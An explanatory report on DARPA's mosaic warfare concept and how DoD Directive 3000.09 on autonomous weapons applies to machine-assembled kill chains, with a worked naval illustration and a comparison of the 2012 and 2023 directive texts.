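# Mosaic Warfare's Human Command and Machine Control under DoD Directive 3000.09

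## What are mosaic warfare and Directive 3000.09?

Mosaic warfare is a US military concept for fighting with many small units that commanders can quickly combine and recombine, instead of a few large ships, aircraft and formations that each carry everything they need. It began at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which announced it in 2017. People set the aims and tasks, and software matches units to the tasks and drafts the plans. The concept's designers call this division of labor human command and machine control.

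Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that carry out some or all of an attack without a person's help. The department issued it in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. Mosaic warfare is a proposed way to organize attacks, and the directive sets conditions on the weapons used in them.

### Kill chains and kill webs

A kill chain is the sequence of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack on a target. For example, a drone might detect an enemy ship and send the ship's position to a headquarters, where an officer decides to attack and a coastal battery then fires a missile. If the drone, the headquarters or the battery fails, or if jamming cuts the radio links between them, there is no attack.

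A single platform often does all of this. A destroyer has its own radar, command center and missiles, so it can fight without outside help, but an enemy who sinks it removes all three at once. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, describes how militaries have moved away from this arrangement. Militaries first linked separate units in a fixed pattern, so that one unit's sensor could guide another unit's weapon and extend its reach. A kill web is more flexible because planners can join its sensors, command nodes and weapons into many different kill chains before a mission starts. Mosaic warfare also lets the chains change during the mission.

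Part of the appeal of mosaic warfare is the number of kill chains it makes possible. Three self-contained ships give a commander three. If the same functions are split among three sensors, three command nodes and three weapons, and any of them can work with any other, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Sinking one ship leaves two chains out of three, whereas destroying one sensor leaves 18 out of 27. With ten of each kind, there would be a thousand chains. Dan Patt, who co-wrote the CSBA study, told Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, that once a commander can connect anything that senses to anything that decides and anything that acts, the enemy has to reckon with thousands of possible attacks.

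These totals are upper limits, calculated as if every unit could reach every other by radio and every weapon suited every target. Neither will be true in a war with heavy jamming, but even a fraction of the combinations would be more than a fixed chain offers.

### Where mosaic warfare came from

DARPA's Strategic Technology Office presented mosaic warfare at an event in Arlington, Virginia, in the summer of 2017. *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (DARPA, August 4, 2017) explains that US forces were losing the advantage that satellites, stealth aircraft and precision munitions had long given them, because other countries could now obtain comparable technology, much of it on the commercial market. New American systems could also take decades to develop, by which time their electronics might be obsolete. The office proposed to seek an advantage in complexity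 instead, by combining cheap systems on demand in more ways than an enemy could follow.

Tom Burns, then the office's director, and Patt, then his deputy, coined the name. They compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, which each fit in only one place, and future units to tiles, which would be simple enough to go anywhere and cheap enough to lose. The announcement used the term "effects webs", which is broader than "kill webs" because the effect need not be destructive. One of DARPA's examples was an operation to counter false information.

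Burns gave Magnuson an example from land warfare. A drone or ground robot goes ahead of the main force and spots an enemy tank. It passes the coordinates back, and a launcher in the rear fires at the tank, which the launcher's crew can't see. Burns said this sounded doable, but the Army could not do it in 2018 because it lacked vehicles to send forward and its equipment had no interfaces for passing on that kind of information.

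The 2020 CSBA study turned the metaphor into a design for a force and its command. DARPA sponsored the study, and Patt had by then left the agency and joined CSBA as a non-resident fellow. The study is therefore best read as a statement of the concept by people who wanted it to succeed, and its favorable findings warrant some skepticism. Its description of the concept is detailed and fairly candid about unsolved problems, including logistics and the military's incompatible radio standards.

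Clark and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a frigate and several unmanned vessels could replace a group of three destroyers, and that a crewed fighter acting as the command node for a group of missiles and drones could replace a section of fighters. They propose breaking up only part of the force, because large crewed ships and aircraft can stay at sea or in the air longer, and allies find them familiar and reassuring. For CSBA's wargames of the concept, they assumed that the smaller units would receive about $100 billion of a projected total of about $2.3 trillion in procurement money between 2019 and 2035.

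Such a force would aim more to confuse the enemy's commanders than to destroy the enemy piece by piece. The study argues that cheap sensors are now so common that neither side can hope to stay unseen. But a force can still hide which of its many visible units matter and what they are about to do together. The study calls this "decision-centric" warfare because the contest is mainly over how quickly and how well each side makes decisions.

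Splitting a force into many small units makes it harder to manage. Each unit does only one or two things, so someone has to combine several for every task, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of units. Human staffs take too long to assemble these groups and plan their movements and supplies, as Clark, Patt and Schramm argued in their April 2019 article *Decision Maneuver*. A junior officer cut off from headquarters by jamming may have no staff at all.

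The paper proposed a software remedy and compared it to the ride-hailing services Uber and Lyft. A commander states a task, the available units in effect bid for it, and an automated controller works out which should carry it out.

### Command and control

Mosaic warfare depends on separating command from control, though soldiers usually speak of "command and control" as one thing. Command is the authority to decide what forces will do, and responsibility for the result. Control is directing the forces as they do it, by assigning units, timing their movements, following events and correcting what goes wrong.

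In the coast example, an admiral who orders that no enemy warship may pass a strait exercises command. The staff officers who work out which drone watches which stretch of water, and which battery stands ready to fire, exercise control on the admiral's behalf. Under human command and machine control, the admiral stays in command and software takes over much of the staff's work. According to the 2019 article, command "must remain centralized with human leaders", while control spreads to machines.

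The word "control" has another use in debates about autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners who want limits on these weapons often ask for "meaningful human control", by which they mean a person's real influence over who or what a weapon attacks. Machine control in mosaic warfare can leave that influence intact, because a program can assign drones to patrol areas without choosing anything to attack. Whether it also chooses targets depends on how much of the planning its designers give it.

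### The directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on November 21, 2012. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted it and later published an annotated copy of the reissued text (Scharre 2023). The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department's leaders can revise it without congressional approval.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds every part of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, the Joint Staff, the defense agencies (DARPA is one) and the combatant commands that run operations in each region. It covers weapons from design and purchase through testing to use in the field. It does not cover unarmed drones or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

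The directive's stated aim is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The Federation of American Scientists, in a report shortly after Carter signed the directive, quoted its long list of possible causes, which includes human error, technical failures such as software errors and broken communications, and enemy actions such as jamming, decoys and cyberattacks.

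The 2023 text adds that minimizing failures means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not holding fire whenever any risk remains. Accordingly, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons but requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some weapons also need approval from senior officials.

The original version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was to lapse on November 21, 2022 unless the department renewed it or certified it as current within five years. On May 8, 2017, the department issued what it called an administrative change, which updated organizational titles and references. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed the full reissue of January 25, 2023. In the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, officials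 attributed the reissue to a decade of change in the department and the world, and to the routine requirement to renew directives at intervals.

Another revision was due in early September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered the "Secretary of War" to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since a September 2025 executive order (Congressional Research Service, 2026). No new text had become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

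### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage ..." This includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop from attacking, because they can still attack without being told to. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the reissued directive kept the 2012 definition almost word for word. The reissue dropped "human" before "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

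A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only targets that a human operator has selected. The target can be a single object or a specific target group, such as one particular formation of tanks. The weapon may search for possible targets, track them, suggest which to hit first, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

The same coastal missile, with the same seeker, may be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. If an officer marks one ship on a screen and the missile homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if the officer sends it to a stretch of sea to attack any warship of a certain class it finds there, because the missile then selects the target.

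Autonomous weapons in this sense are not new. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters as early as the 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, is a harder case. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The article concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is operated in practice as a semi-autonomous one. A weapon's category therefore depends on how a military sets it up and uses it, as well as on its hardware. This makes classification harder when software changes how units work together from one hour to the next.

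### Two different lines

Mosaic warfare divides work between human command and machine control, while the directive classifies weapons by whether a human selects the targets they engage. Software might do nearly all the work of control, choosing the drone, the headquarters and the battery, but if an officer still chose the target ship, the weapon would be semi-autonomous. An officer might also plan a mission on paper and launch an autonomous weapon, such as a radar-hunting drone that selects its own targets.

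The difficult cases lie between these. Suppose the admiral orders the strait closed, and the software returns a complete plan that already names the ships to attack and the missiles to use. The admiral approves it. A person has kept command throughout, as the concept promises, but it is not obvious whether the admiral or the software selected the targets. It is also not obvious that the directive covers the software, since it governs weapon systems and the software fires nothing itself. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes rewriting the definition to clearly cover such software. Under the current wording, the question is which machine-assembled kill chains count as autonomous weapon systems, and which of those need senior approval before anyone may build or field them.

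## What does the human decide, and what does the machine decide, in mosaic warfare?

In the planning process that Clark and colleagues proposed in 2020, people set the tasks, decide which units may take part, and choose the plan. Software called the control system does most of the rest. This software did not yet exist, so CSBA used a simplified stand-in for its wargames. Some details below come from that stand-in, and a working control system might differ.

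The admiral who must close a strait can serve as an example throughout. This is only an illustration, with imaginary units and made-up scores.

### Task orders

A human commander first forms an overall approach to the operation, based on the strategy and superiors' instructions, then turns it into tasks and enters them into the control system. In the wargames, players typed in task orders that gave each task's nature, context, place, timing and priority, and how much risk they would accept.

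The commander also selects an estimate of the enemy force's size and effectiveness. The control system uses this estimate to compare plans, so a mistake in the estimate would affect everything the system proposes.

In the illustration, the admiral writes two task orders. The more important one is to stop enemy warships from passing through the strait between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. The other is to watch an enemy-held island to the south during the same hours. The admiral is willing to lose unmanned units but wants crewed ships to stay out of enemy missile range. Neither order names a particular ship.

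### Choosing the forces

Next, the control system identifies which units it can reach. Because jamming may cut some links, Clark and colleagues propose that commanders direct the forces they can still contact, rather than depend on a network that connects everyone in a fixed hierarchy. The control system leaves out units that are too hard to reach or not needed for the tasks, and keeps the number under each commander manageable.

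With a large force, the control system would divide the units into cells, each under its own commander. It would keep related tasks in the same cell, because commanders who cannot reliably talk to each other might make conflicting plans. The software would therefore help decide who commands which forces, a decision most officers would regard as part of command.

The commander then chooses, from the units within reach, those that the control system may use. In the illustration, the control system can reach eight of the ten units in the area. The admiral holds back a destroyer to guard the port, which leaves seven:

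- two drones and an unmanned radar boat, which act as sensors
- a frigate and a patrol aircraft, which act as command nodes
- a shore battery and an unmanned missile boat, which carry the weapons

### Bids and kill chains

The control system queries each of these units about what it could contribute to each task. Each unit sends back a bid, which contains data such as its position, abilities and physical condition. A bid is good if the unit would add a lot to a working kill chain, for example because it is close, fast, in good repair and likely to succeed.

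The units also do some of the planning. In the study's diagram of the process, they "nominate and refine execution tactics". Clark and colleagues add that the control system could be simpler if the units were more capable. A small crewed unit, or an unmanned vehicle with its own planning software, could work out a complex approach from simple directions, much as a ride-hailing driver finds a way around traffic without help from the app.

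In the diagram, the control system then "constructs kill chain sets from available capabilities". The wargame's stand-in for this system used a kind of auction to assign units to tasks, starting with the most important.

In the illustration, each bid is a single number, the estimated chance that the unit will do its part.

| Unit | Role | Bid to close the strait | Bid to watch the island |
|---|---|---|---|
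| Drone A | Sensor | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Drone B | Sensor | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Radar boat | Sensor | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Frigate | Command node | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Patrol aircraft | Command node | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Shore battery | Weapon | 0.8 | None |
| Missile boat | Weapon | 0.6 | None |

Closing the strait takes one sensor, one command node and one weapon, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible kill chains. If the units succeed or fail independently, a chain's chance of success is the product of its three bids. The best chain is Drone A, the frigate and the shore battery, with a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

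Suppose each unit can serve only one task at a time. Watching the island takes a sensor and a command node. The best remaining pair is Drone B and the patrol aircraft, at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

### Courses of action

A course of action specifies the units, tactics and movements for every task. The control system tests possible combinations in simulations, then proposes one or more courses of action.

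The simulations have to be fast, because a commander who must decide in seconds cannot use a detailed model that takes minutes to run. Clark and colleagues suggest using machine learning, in which software learns to predict results from data about earlier operations or exercises. People often cannot trace such a prediction back to the data behind it, so Clark and colleagues want the control system to explain its plans, for instance with a diagram of the units' movements, the parts of the kill chain and the communications they need.

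In the wargames, the stand-in offered three courses of action at a time, each with a score that combined the force's expected effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the task orders. The players paid close attention to the score when choosing, although it was not a true measure of the force's capability. Whoever designs such a score therefore has some influence over which plan the commander picks.

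The control system might also propose combinations that no staff would normally consider. According to the study, an unusual plan might have a lower estimated chance of success but work better in practice because the enemy would not expect it.

In the example, the control system proposes two courses of action. The first uses the chains worked out above, with a 0.65 chance of closing the strait and a 0.45 chance of watching the island. The second replaces the shore battery with the missile boat, which would attack from an unexpected direction. This lowers the chance of closing the strait to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.49, and leaves the chance of watching the island unchanged.

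### Accepting a plan or trying again

The commander and staff check that the proposed plans fit the strategy and their superiors' guidance. This takes time, which limits how many tasks one commander can manage. A unit may also move away, lose contact or come under attack while people are still reading the plan.

A commander who dislikes all the proposals can change the task orders and run the control system again. This was the only option for players in the wargames, who could not put together their own plans because CSBA wanted to stop them from falling back on familiar, predictable tactics. Players could change inputs such as the estimate of the enemy force, the priorities of the tasks, the preference for crewed or unmanned units, and how much surveillance to include.

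It is unclear whether this rule would apply in a real war. Elsewhere, Clark and colleagues expect commanders, at least at first, to "adjust or revise operational plans" before issuing orders. A commander who can edit a plan can remove one attack and keep the rest. Under the wargame rule, the commander would have to reword the task and see whether the next proposal still included the attack.

In the illustration, the admiral thinks a 0.45 chance of success is too low for the island. Under the wargame rule, the admiral cannot swap the drones directly, so the admiral makes the island the top priority and runs the control system again. Drone A and the patrol aircraft now watch the island, with a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of success. The radar boat takes Drone A's place at the strait, where the chance of success falls to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.50, which the admiral accepts.

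The admiral only wanted a better watch on the island, but the change also means a different machine, with a different radar, will look for warships in the strait. An admiral who read only the scores might miss this.

### Orders, execution and reports

After the commander chooses a course of action, the units receive their orders and "operate autonomously once tasked". In the study, this applies to both crewed and unmanned units. Units that lose contact use their own sensors and software to estimate where the other units are and what they are doing.

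When the units finish a task, they report the results, including damage to the enemy. They also report if they cannot carry out the task, or if something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force. Some unmanned units might use machine learning to recognize targets or avoid threats, although according to the study they do not need it to carry out their tasks.

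In the illustration, a staff officer sends the orders. At 4 a.m. the radar boat detects two ships in the strait and passes their positions to the frigate, which directs the shore battery to fire. The radar boat later reports that one ship is sinking and the other has turned back.

This could happen in two ways. An officer on the frigate might check that each ship is an enemy warship and then order each shot. Or the frigate's software might pass the radar boat's data straight to the battery, which would fire without anyone checking the targets. The study's process allows both because it has no separate step for a person to approve each shot.

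### How the machine's share would grow

The study defines autonomy as the delegation of part of decision-making to a person, a machine or both. By this definition, autonomy is a way of dividing decisions between people and machines, and commanders can change it without changing the equipment.

Clark and colleagues expect the control system to start by supporting decisions and later to manage the execution of tasks, as its users gain confidence in it. Human staffs would issue the orders at first, and the control system would eventually take this over. Commanders would begin by examining its recommendations closely, but might accept them more readily if it built a good record. Players in the wargames accepted most of its plans from early on.

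The study gives no timetable for these changes and no test that the control system must pass first. The changes depend on users' confidence, which may grow faster than the software improves.

The change in who issues orders could remove a check on the plan. A staff officer who writes out orders has to read the plan in detail. If the plan for the strait had the battery firing across a ferry route, the officer might notice and tell the admiral. If the control system sent the orders, perhaps nobody would look at the plan again between the admiral's approval and the units' first report.

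The study limits the machine's role, because mosaic warfare assumes only narrow AI, which does a particular job, such as predicting how an operation will turn out. A control system that decided which tasks to do, wrote its own task orders and approved its own course of action would be "general AI".

The label is a little misleading. A fairly simple program could copy task orders from a template and approve whichever plan scored highest, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. It would differ from the proposed control system mainly in how much authority people had given it.

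Under this limit, the control system could still issue orders and manage an attack, as long as a person had set the tasks and approved the plan. It could also choose which individual ships to attack, because the study's example of general AI does not include choosing targets.

### Different names for the machine's role

Clark and colleagues call the machine's part in the process "machine control" in the study's headings, "machine-enabled control system" in most of the text, and "machine-assisted control" in the diagram. Taken literally, "machine control" suggests that the machine directs the forces, while "machine-assisted control" suggests that a person directs them with the machine's help. The study uses the terms interchangeably, but "machine-assisted control" better describes the early stage, and "machine control" the later one.

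US military doctrine does not separate command from control as sharply as the study does. A National Defense University Press article (2024) quotes the doctrine that "control is inherent in command." On this view, a machine that performs control is exercising part of the commander's authority, so the commander cannot treat its work as separate from command.

Clark and Patt later joined the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, where they more often wrote about "decision support". In *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War* (Breaking Defense, 2021), a commentary on the Pentagon's plan to link all the services' forces, they wrote that decision-support systems would help commanders "package their forces" for missions.

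Clark's *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper for a December 2021 symposium of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, divides the work between human and machine much as the 2020 study did, but calls the software "machine-enabled decision support systems". Neither mentions a later stage in which the software would issue orders itself.

In another respect, the 2021 paper gives the software more to do, because Clark wants it to help commanders plan a whole series of engagements. A commander might open with many feints and probes, then attack the main targets, and finish with unexpected moves against the rest. The 2020 study expected the control system to free commanders to concentrate on such planning, which soldiers call operational art. In the 2021 paper, the software also advises on it, though the commander still decides.

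The Hudson researchers also changed their account of how the machine would draft its plans. In the 2020 study, the control system would be able to check every combination of units and tactics. In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt judged that building each plan from scratch would probably take too long. They suggested that the software start from "playbooks", which are collections of courses of action from earlier operations or simulations, and adapt them to the mission.

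Their colleague Timothy Walton made a similar proposal in a slide presentation, *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, which reuses the 2020 diagram. With this method, the people who compile the playbooks would influence a plan before the commander writes any task orders. If the old plans favored certain kinds of targets, the new ones might too.

Clark has also argued that the amount of human involvement should depend on the mission. Seapower's *Analyst* (2022) quoted Clark as saying that 90 percent of the Defense Department's missions lie in a "messy middle" between full automation and remote control. One example was the Triton, a large Navy surveillance drone. It can operate on its own, but Clark said people would have to run its sensors and tell it where to go if the Navy wanted it to find targets for missile attacks.

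In written testimony to a House subcommittee the following year, Clark (2023) put more emphasis on the drawbacks of human involvement, arguing that in most missions more involvement by operators is likely to worsen performance because machines can now exchange data without people in between. This is consistent with the earlier remarks if people contribute judgment that machines lack and let the machines pass messages. But in a kill chain, the person who passes on a target's position may also be the one who notices that it is wrong.

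### When a target could enter the plan

Clark and colleagues do not specify when a person or machine first names a particular target. This could happen at several points, depending on how the commander words the task orders and how much detail the control system puts into its plans. The table lists the steps of the process in order and marks those where it could happen.

| Step | Who acts | Could a particular target first be named here? |
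|---|---|---|
| 1. Form an overall approach | Commander | **Yes**, if superiors have ordered an attack on a known target |
| 2. Write task orders and estimate the enemy force | Commander | **Yes**, if an order names one ship instead of "enemy warships" |
| 3. Find the units in communication | Control system | No |
| 4. Choose the units available for tasking | Commander | No |
| 5. Send bids and suggest tactics | Units | **Yes**, if a unit suggests attacking a ship that it is already tracking |
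| 6. Build kill chains and propose courses of action | Control system | **Yes**, if the plan matches weapons to particular ships |
| 7. Accept a plan, or change the tasks and rerun | Commander, with staff | **Yes**, if the commander adds a target to the task orders before a rerun |
| 8. Issue orders | Staff at first, later the control system | No, if the orders only pass on the accepted plan |
| 9. Carry out the tasks | Units | **Yes**, if the plan gave only an area or a type of target |
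| 10. Report results and new conditions | Units | **Yes**, if a report identifies a new ship for a later task |

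## What does the directive require, and what changed in 2023?

The 2023 directive sets rules on design, testing and operator controls for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system it covers. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which three high-ranking Pentagon officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not mention mosaic warfare or kill chains, so applying it to them takes some interpretation.

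### Design and testing

The central rule requires the military to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that never go to senior review. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that this wording has not changed since 2012. American diplomats had made it a centerpiece of their position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been a significant step.

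The directive does not define "appropriate", which leaves open whether approving a machine's plan is enough. The rule concerns what a weapon's design makes possible, not how people use it. A weapon might therefore comply because it gives an officer the time and information to think, even if the officer then approves every attack without reviewing it. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which state when forces may fire.

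The services must test each weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions, including the countermeasures an enemy might take. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unlimited in time and geography.

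Suppose the missile boat's missiles in the strait example can search for warships on their own. A missile that was still searching an hour after the admiral's task ended, or that followed a ship into a neutral port, would break this rule, so its designers would have to build in limits.

Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which may appear only when the parts of a system interact. The 2012 version attributed such behavior to complex operational environments. The 2023 version names no cause, so it more easily covers behavior that arises when units affect one another. This is useful for a kill web, but the duty applies to each weapon system, and the directive does not require anyone to test every combination that a weapon might join.

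### Operator controls

The directive requires that trained operators can readily understand the screens and controls they use to make decisions about attacks. The display could, for instance, show which actions the operators have to take and which the weapon will take by itself. It must also show the weapon's status clearly, and there must be clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. An officer on the frigate should therefore be able to tell whether the shore battery is waiting for an order or will fire as soon as the radar boat reports a ship.

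In mosaic warfare, the most important screen may be the one on which the admiral compares courses of action. The interface rules apply to that screen only if the control system is part of a weapon system. If it is not, officers could see the battery's status clearly but have little information about why the software chose that battery.

The 2023 text also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Scharre connects this addition to the rise of deep learning after 2012, because people often cannot explain the output of deep neural networks.

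The directive's interface rules don't require that an operator be able to call off a missile in flight. Only an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon must, by definition, let a person stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. For weapons that use AI, the directive also repeats the department's 2020 ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

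### What the directive does not cover

The 2023 text excludes:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without people on board
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Many units in a mosaic force would fall outside the directive if officials considered them one at a time. In the strait, the two drones and the radar boat serve only as sensors, so if they are unarmed, the directive does not apply to them as platforms. But the radar boat might still supply the only information used to direct a missile.

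The directive excludes unarmed platforms. Critics complained that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first used them for surveillance and armed them later. Human Rights Watch suggested that the 2023 rules on modified weapons might address this complaint.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, which matters most for the control system because it fires nothing itself. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, so whether the control system counts as one depends partly on that dictionary.

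### Exemptions from senior review

Autonomous weapons need senior review unless they qualify for an exemption. This includes non-autonomous weapons that the military modifies to work autonomously, and weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The Department of Defense exempts four categories, which go through the ordinary procurement process instead:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
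2. operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers
3. operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in use on operations
4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming

The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only if the targets are "materiel", the military's word for equipment as opposed to people. People could still be hurt, because Scharre's examples of materiel targets include aircraft and vehicles, which may have crews.

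The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be important for mosaic warfare, which relies on large numbers of them. Scharre noticed that this exemption lacks the condition about time-critical or overwhelming attacks. To qualify, a supervised weapon that protects a crewed frigate must be intercepting such an attack, while one that protects an uncrewed missile boat only has to be defending the boat. The directive does not define how far defense extends. Shooting down a missile aimed at the boat would clearly qualify, but sinking a warship that might attack the boat later is more doubtful.

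The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It defines them by what they are intended to do, but defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. A weapon could therefore fit both definitions, and would probably avoid review, if its software could pick targets but the military planned to let only operators pick them. The Altius drone, which Just Security said was operated in practice as a semi-autonomous weapon, may be an example.

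Intent can change in the field, so the directive also restricts the regional commanders who use the weapons. They must not let anyone use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. If the shore battery had qualified as semi-autonomous and jamming then cut it off from its officers, the admiral could not order it to start hunting for ships by itself without that approval.

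### The flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart to help officials work out whether a proposed weapon needs senior review. It has four yes-or-no questions:

- Does an earlier approval already cover the weapon, or is it only intended for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend crewed platforms or installations from time-critical or saturation attacks?
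- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

If the answer to any question is yes, development or fielding can go ahead under the usual procurement rules. Otherwise, the weapon goes to senior review, and officials must not develop or field it without approval.

Among the weapons in the strait, a shore battery that fires only at ships an officer has picked does not need review. It does need review if it has a mode in which its missiles search the strait for any enemy warship, because stopping ships from passing is not the kind of defense the exemptions describe. A gun on the frigate that automatically shoots down incoming missiles does not need review if a sailor is watching and can stop it. Neither does a similar gun on the uncrewed missile boat, if a sailor on the frigate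 can step in.

The chart begins with a proposed autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, so it doesn't help a team decide whether something is a weapon system. A team that regarded its control system as planning software might never consult the chart.

### The senior reviewers

Before formal development, a weapon under review needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Before fielding, it needs approval from all three reviewers again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

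For the largest procurement programs, formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B. For other programs, it starts after a preliminary design review, once engineers have reduced the main technical risks. Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations, not tests, exercises or experiments, so sending a prototype on a real mission would count. DARPA or one of the services could therefore link early prototypes into kill chains during an exercise without senior review, as long as no weapon among them had entered formal development.

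Before formal development, the reviewers must verify that:

- the design allows appropriate human judgment in the weapon's expected "planning and employment processes"
- the weapon will keep its attacks within the intended time, area and other limits
- the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets
- the design deals with safety, tampering and cybersecurity
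- there are plans for realistic tests and, if the weapon uses AI, for following the department's AI principles
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

Before the military fields a weapon, the reviewers need evidence instead of plans. Tests must have covered realistic conditions and shown that programmers can quickly correct unintended behavior. The reviewers must also verify that operators are adequately trained, the interface is understandable, and lawyers have completed a full review. Someone must watch for later changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

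The reference to planning processes is new in the 2023 version. Scharre welcomed it because how people use a weapon can affect its safety and even its lawfulness. The reference could also bring the control system into a review indirectly. If the Navy proposed an autonomous missile for use in a mosaic force, reviewers would have to ask whether a commander who received plans from the control system could still exercise judgment over the missile's attacks. They would not have that opportunity if the missile were exempt from review.

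An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive gives no measure of substantial change, which makes the rule hard to apply to kill chains that change during a mission.

### Waivers and the working group

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in it. Scharre calls this an escape clause from the approval process. The 2023 directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Proposed legislation in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, explain the reasons for the waiver and state how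 long it should last.

A waiver removes the need for senior approval but not the general rules on design, testing and operator controls, which are in other parts of the directive. The 2012 waiver clause expressly kept the legal review in place, but the 2023 clause does not. Read literally, the 2023 clause could allow a waiver to free the senior officials from checking that the legal review is complete. However, a separate provision still requires the services to have lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify.

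The 2023 directive also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which supports the senior reviewers and, when a service or defense agency asks, advises whether a weapon needs review. Its members represent the offices responsible for policy, procurement, research, testing, law and AI, along with parts of the Joint Staff, including the directorate for command, control and communications. This mix is sensible because a kill web would need expertise from most of these offices.

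The group only advises, and it advises on whether a weapon needs review only if someone asks. As a partial safeguard, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that procurement rules require officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check, so that no weapon goes unreviewed because nobody considered the question. The safeguard is weaker for software, because a team that does not think it is building a weapon would see no exemption to document.

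### The 2012 and 2023 versions compared

The table shows the changes that matter most for networked kill chains. The 2012 column includes the Department of Defense's 2017 administrative changes.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | "The determination that" a target or group is to be engaged | "The identification of" a target or group for engagement |
| Who selects targets for a semi-autonomous weapon | A "human operator" | An "operator", defined as a person who operates a platform or weapon system |
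| Specific target group | Not defined | A discrete group, such as a particular flotilla; a general class or type does not count |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded |
| Exempt defense of crewed bases and platforms | Static defense of bases and onboard defense of platforms; no human targets | Adds "networked defense"; materiel targets only |
| Exempt defense of uncrewed vehicles | None | Allowed with operator supervision, against materiel targets |
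| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No equivalent clause |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No specific rule | New review if the changes are substantial |
| Waiver of senior review | Three reviewers request it; legal review still required | Any one of four officials may request it; no express exception for legal review |

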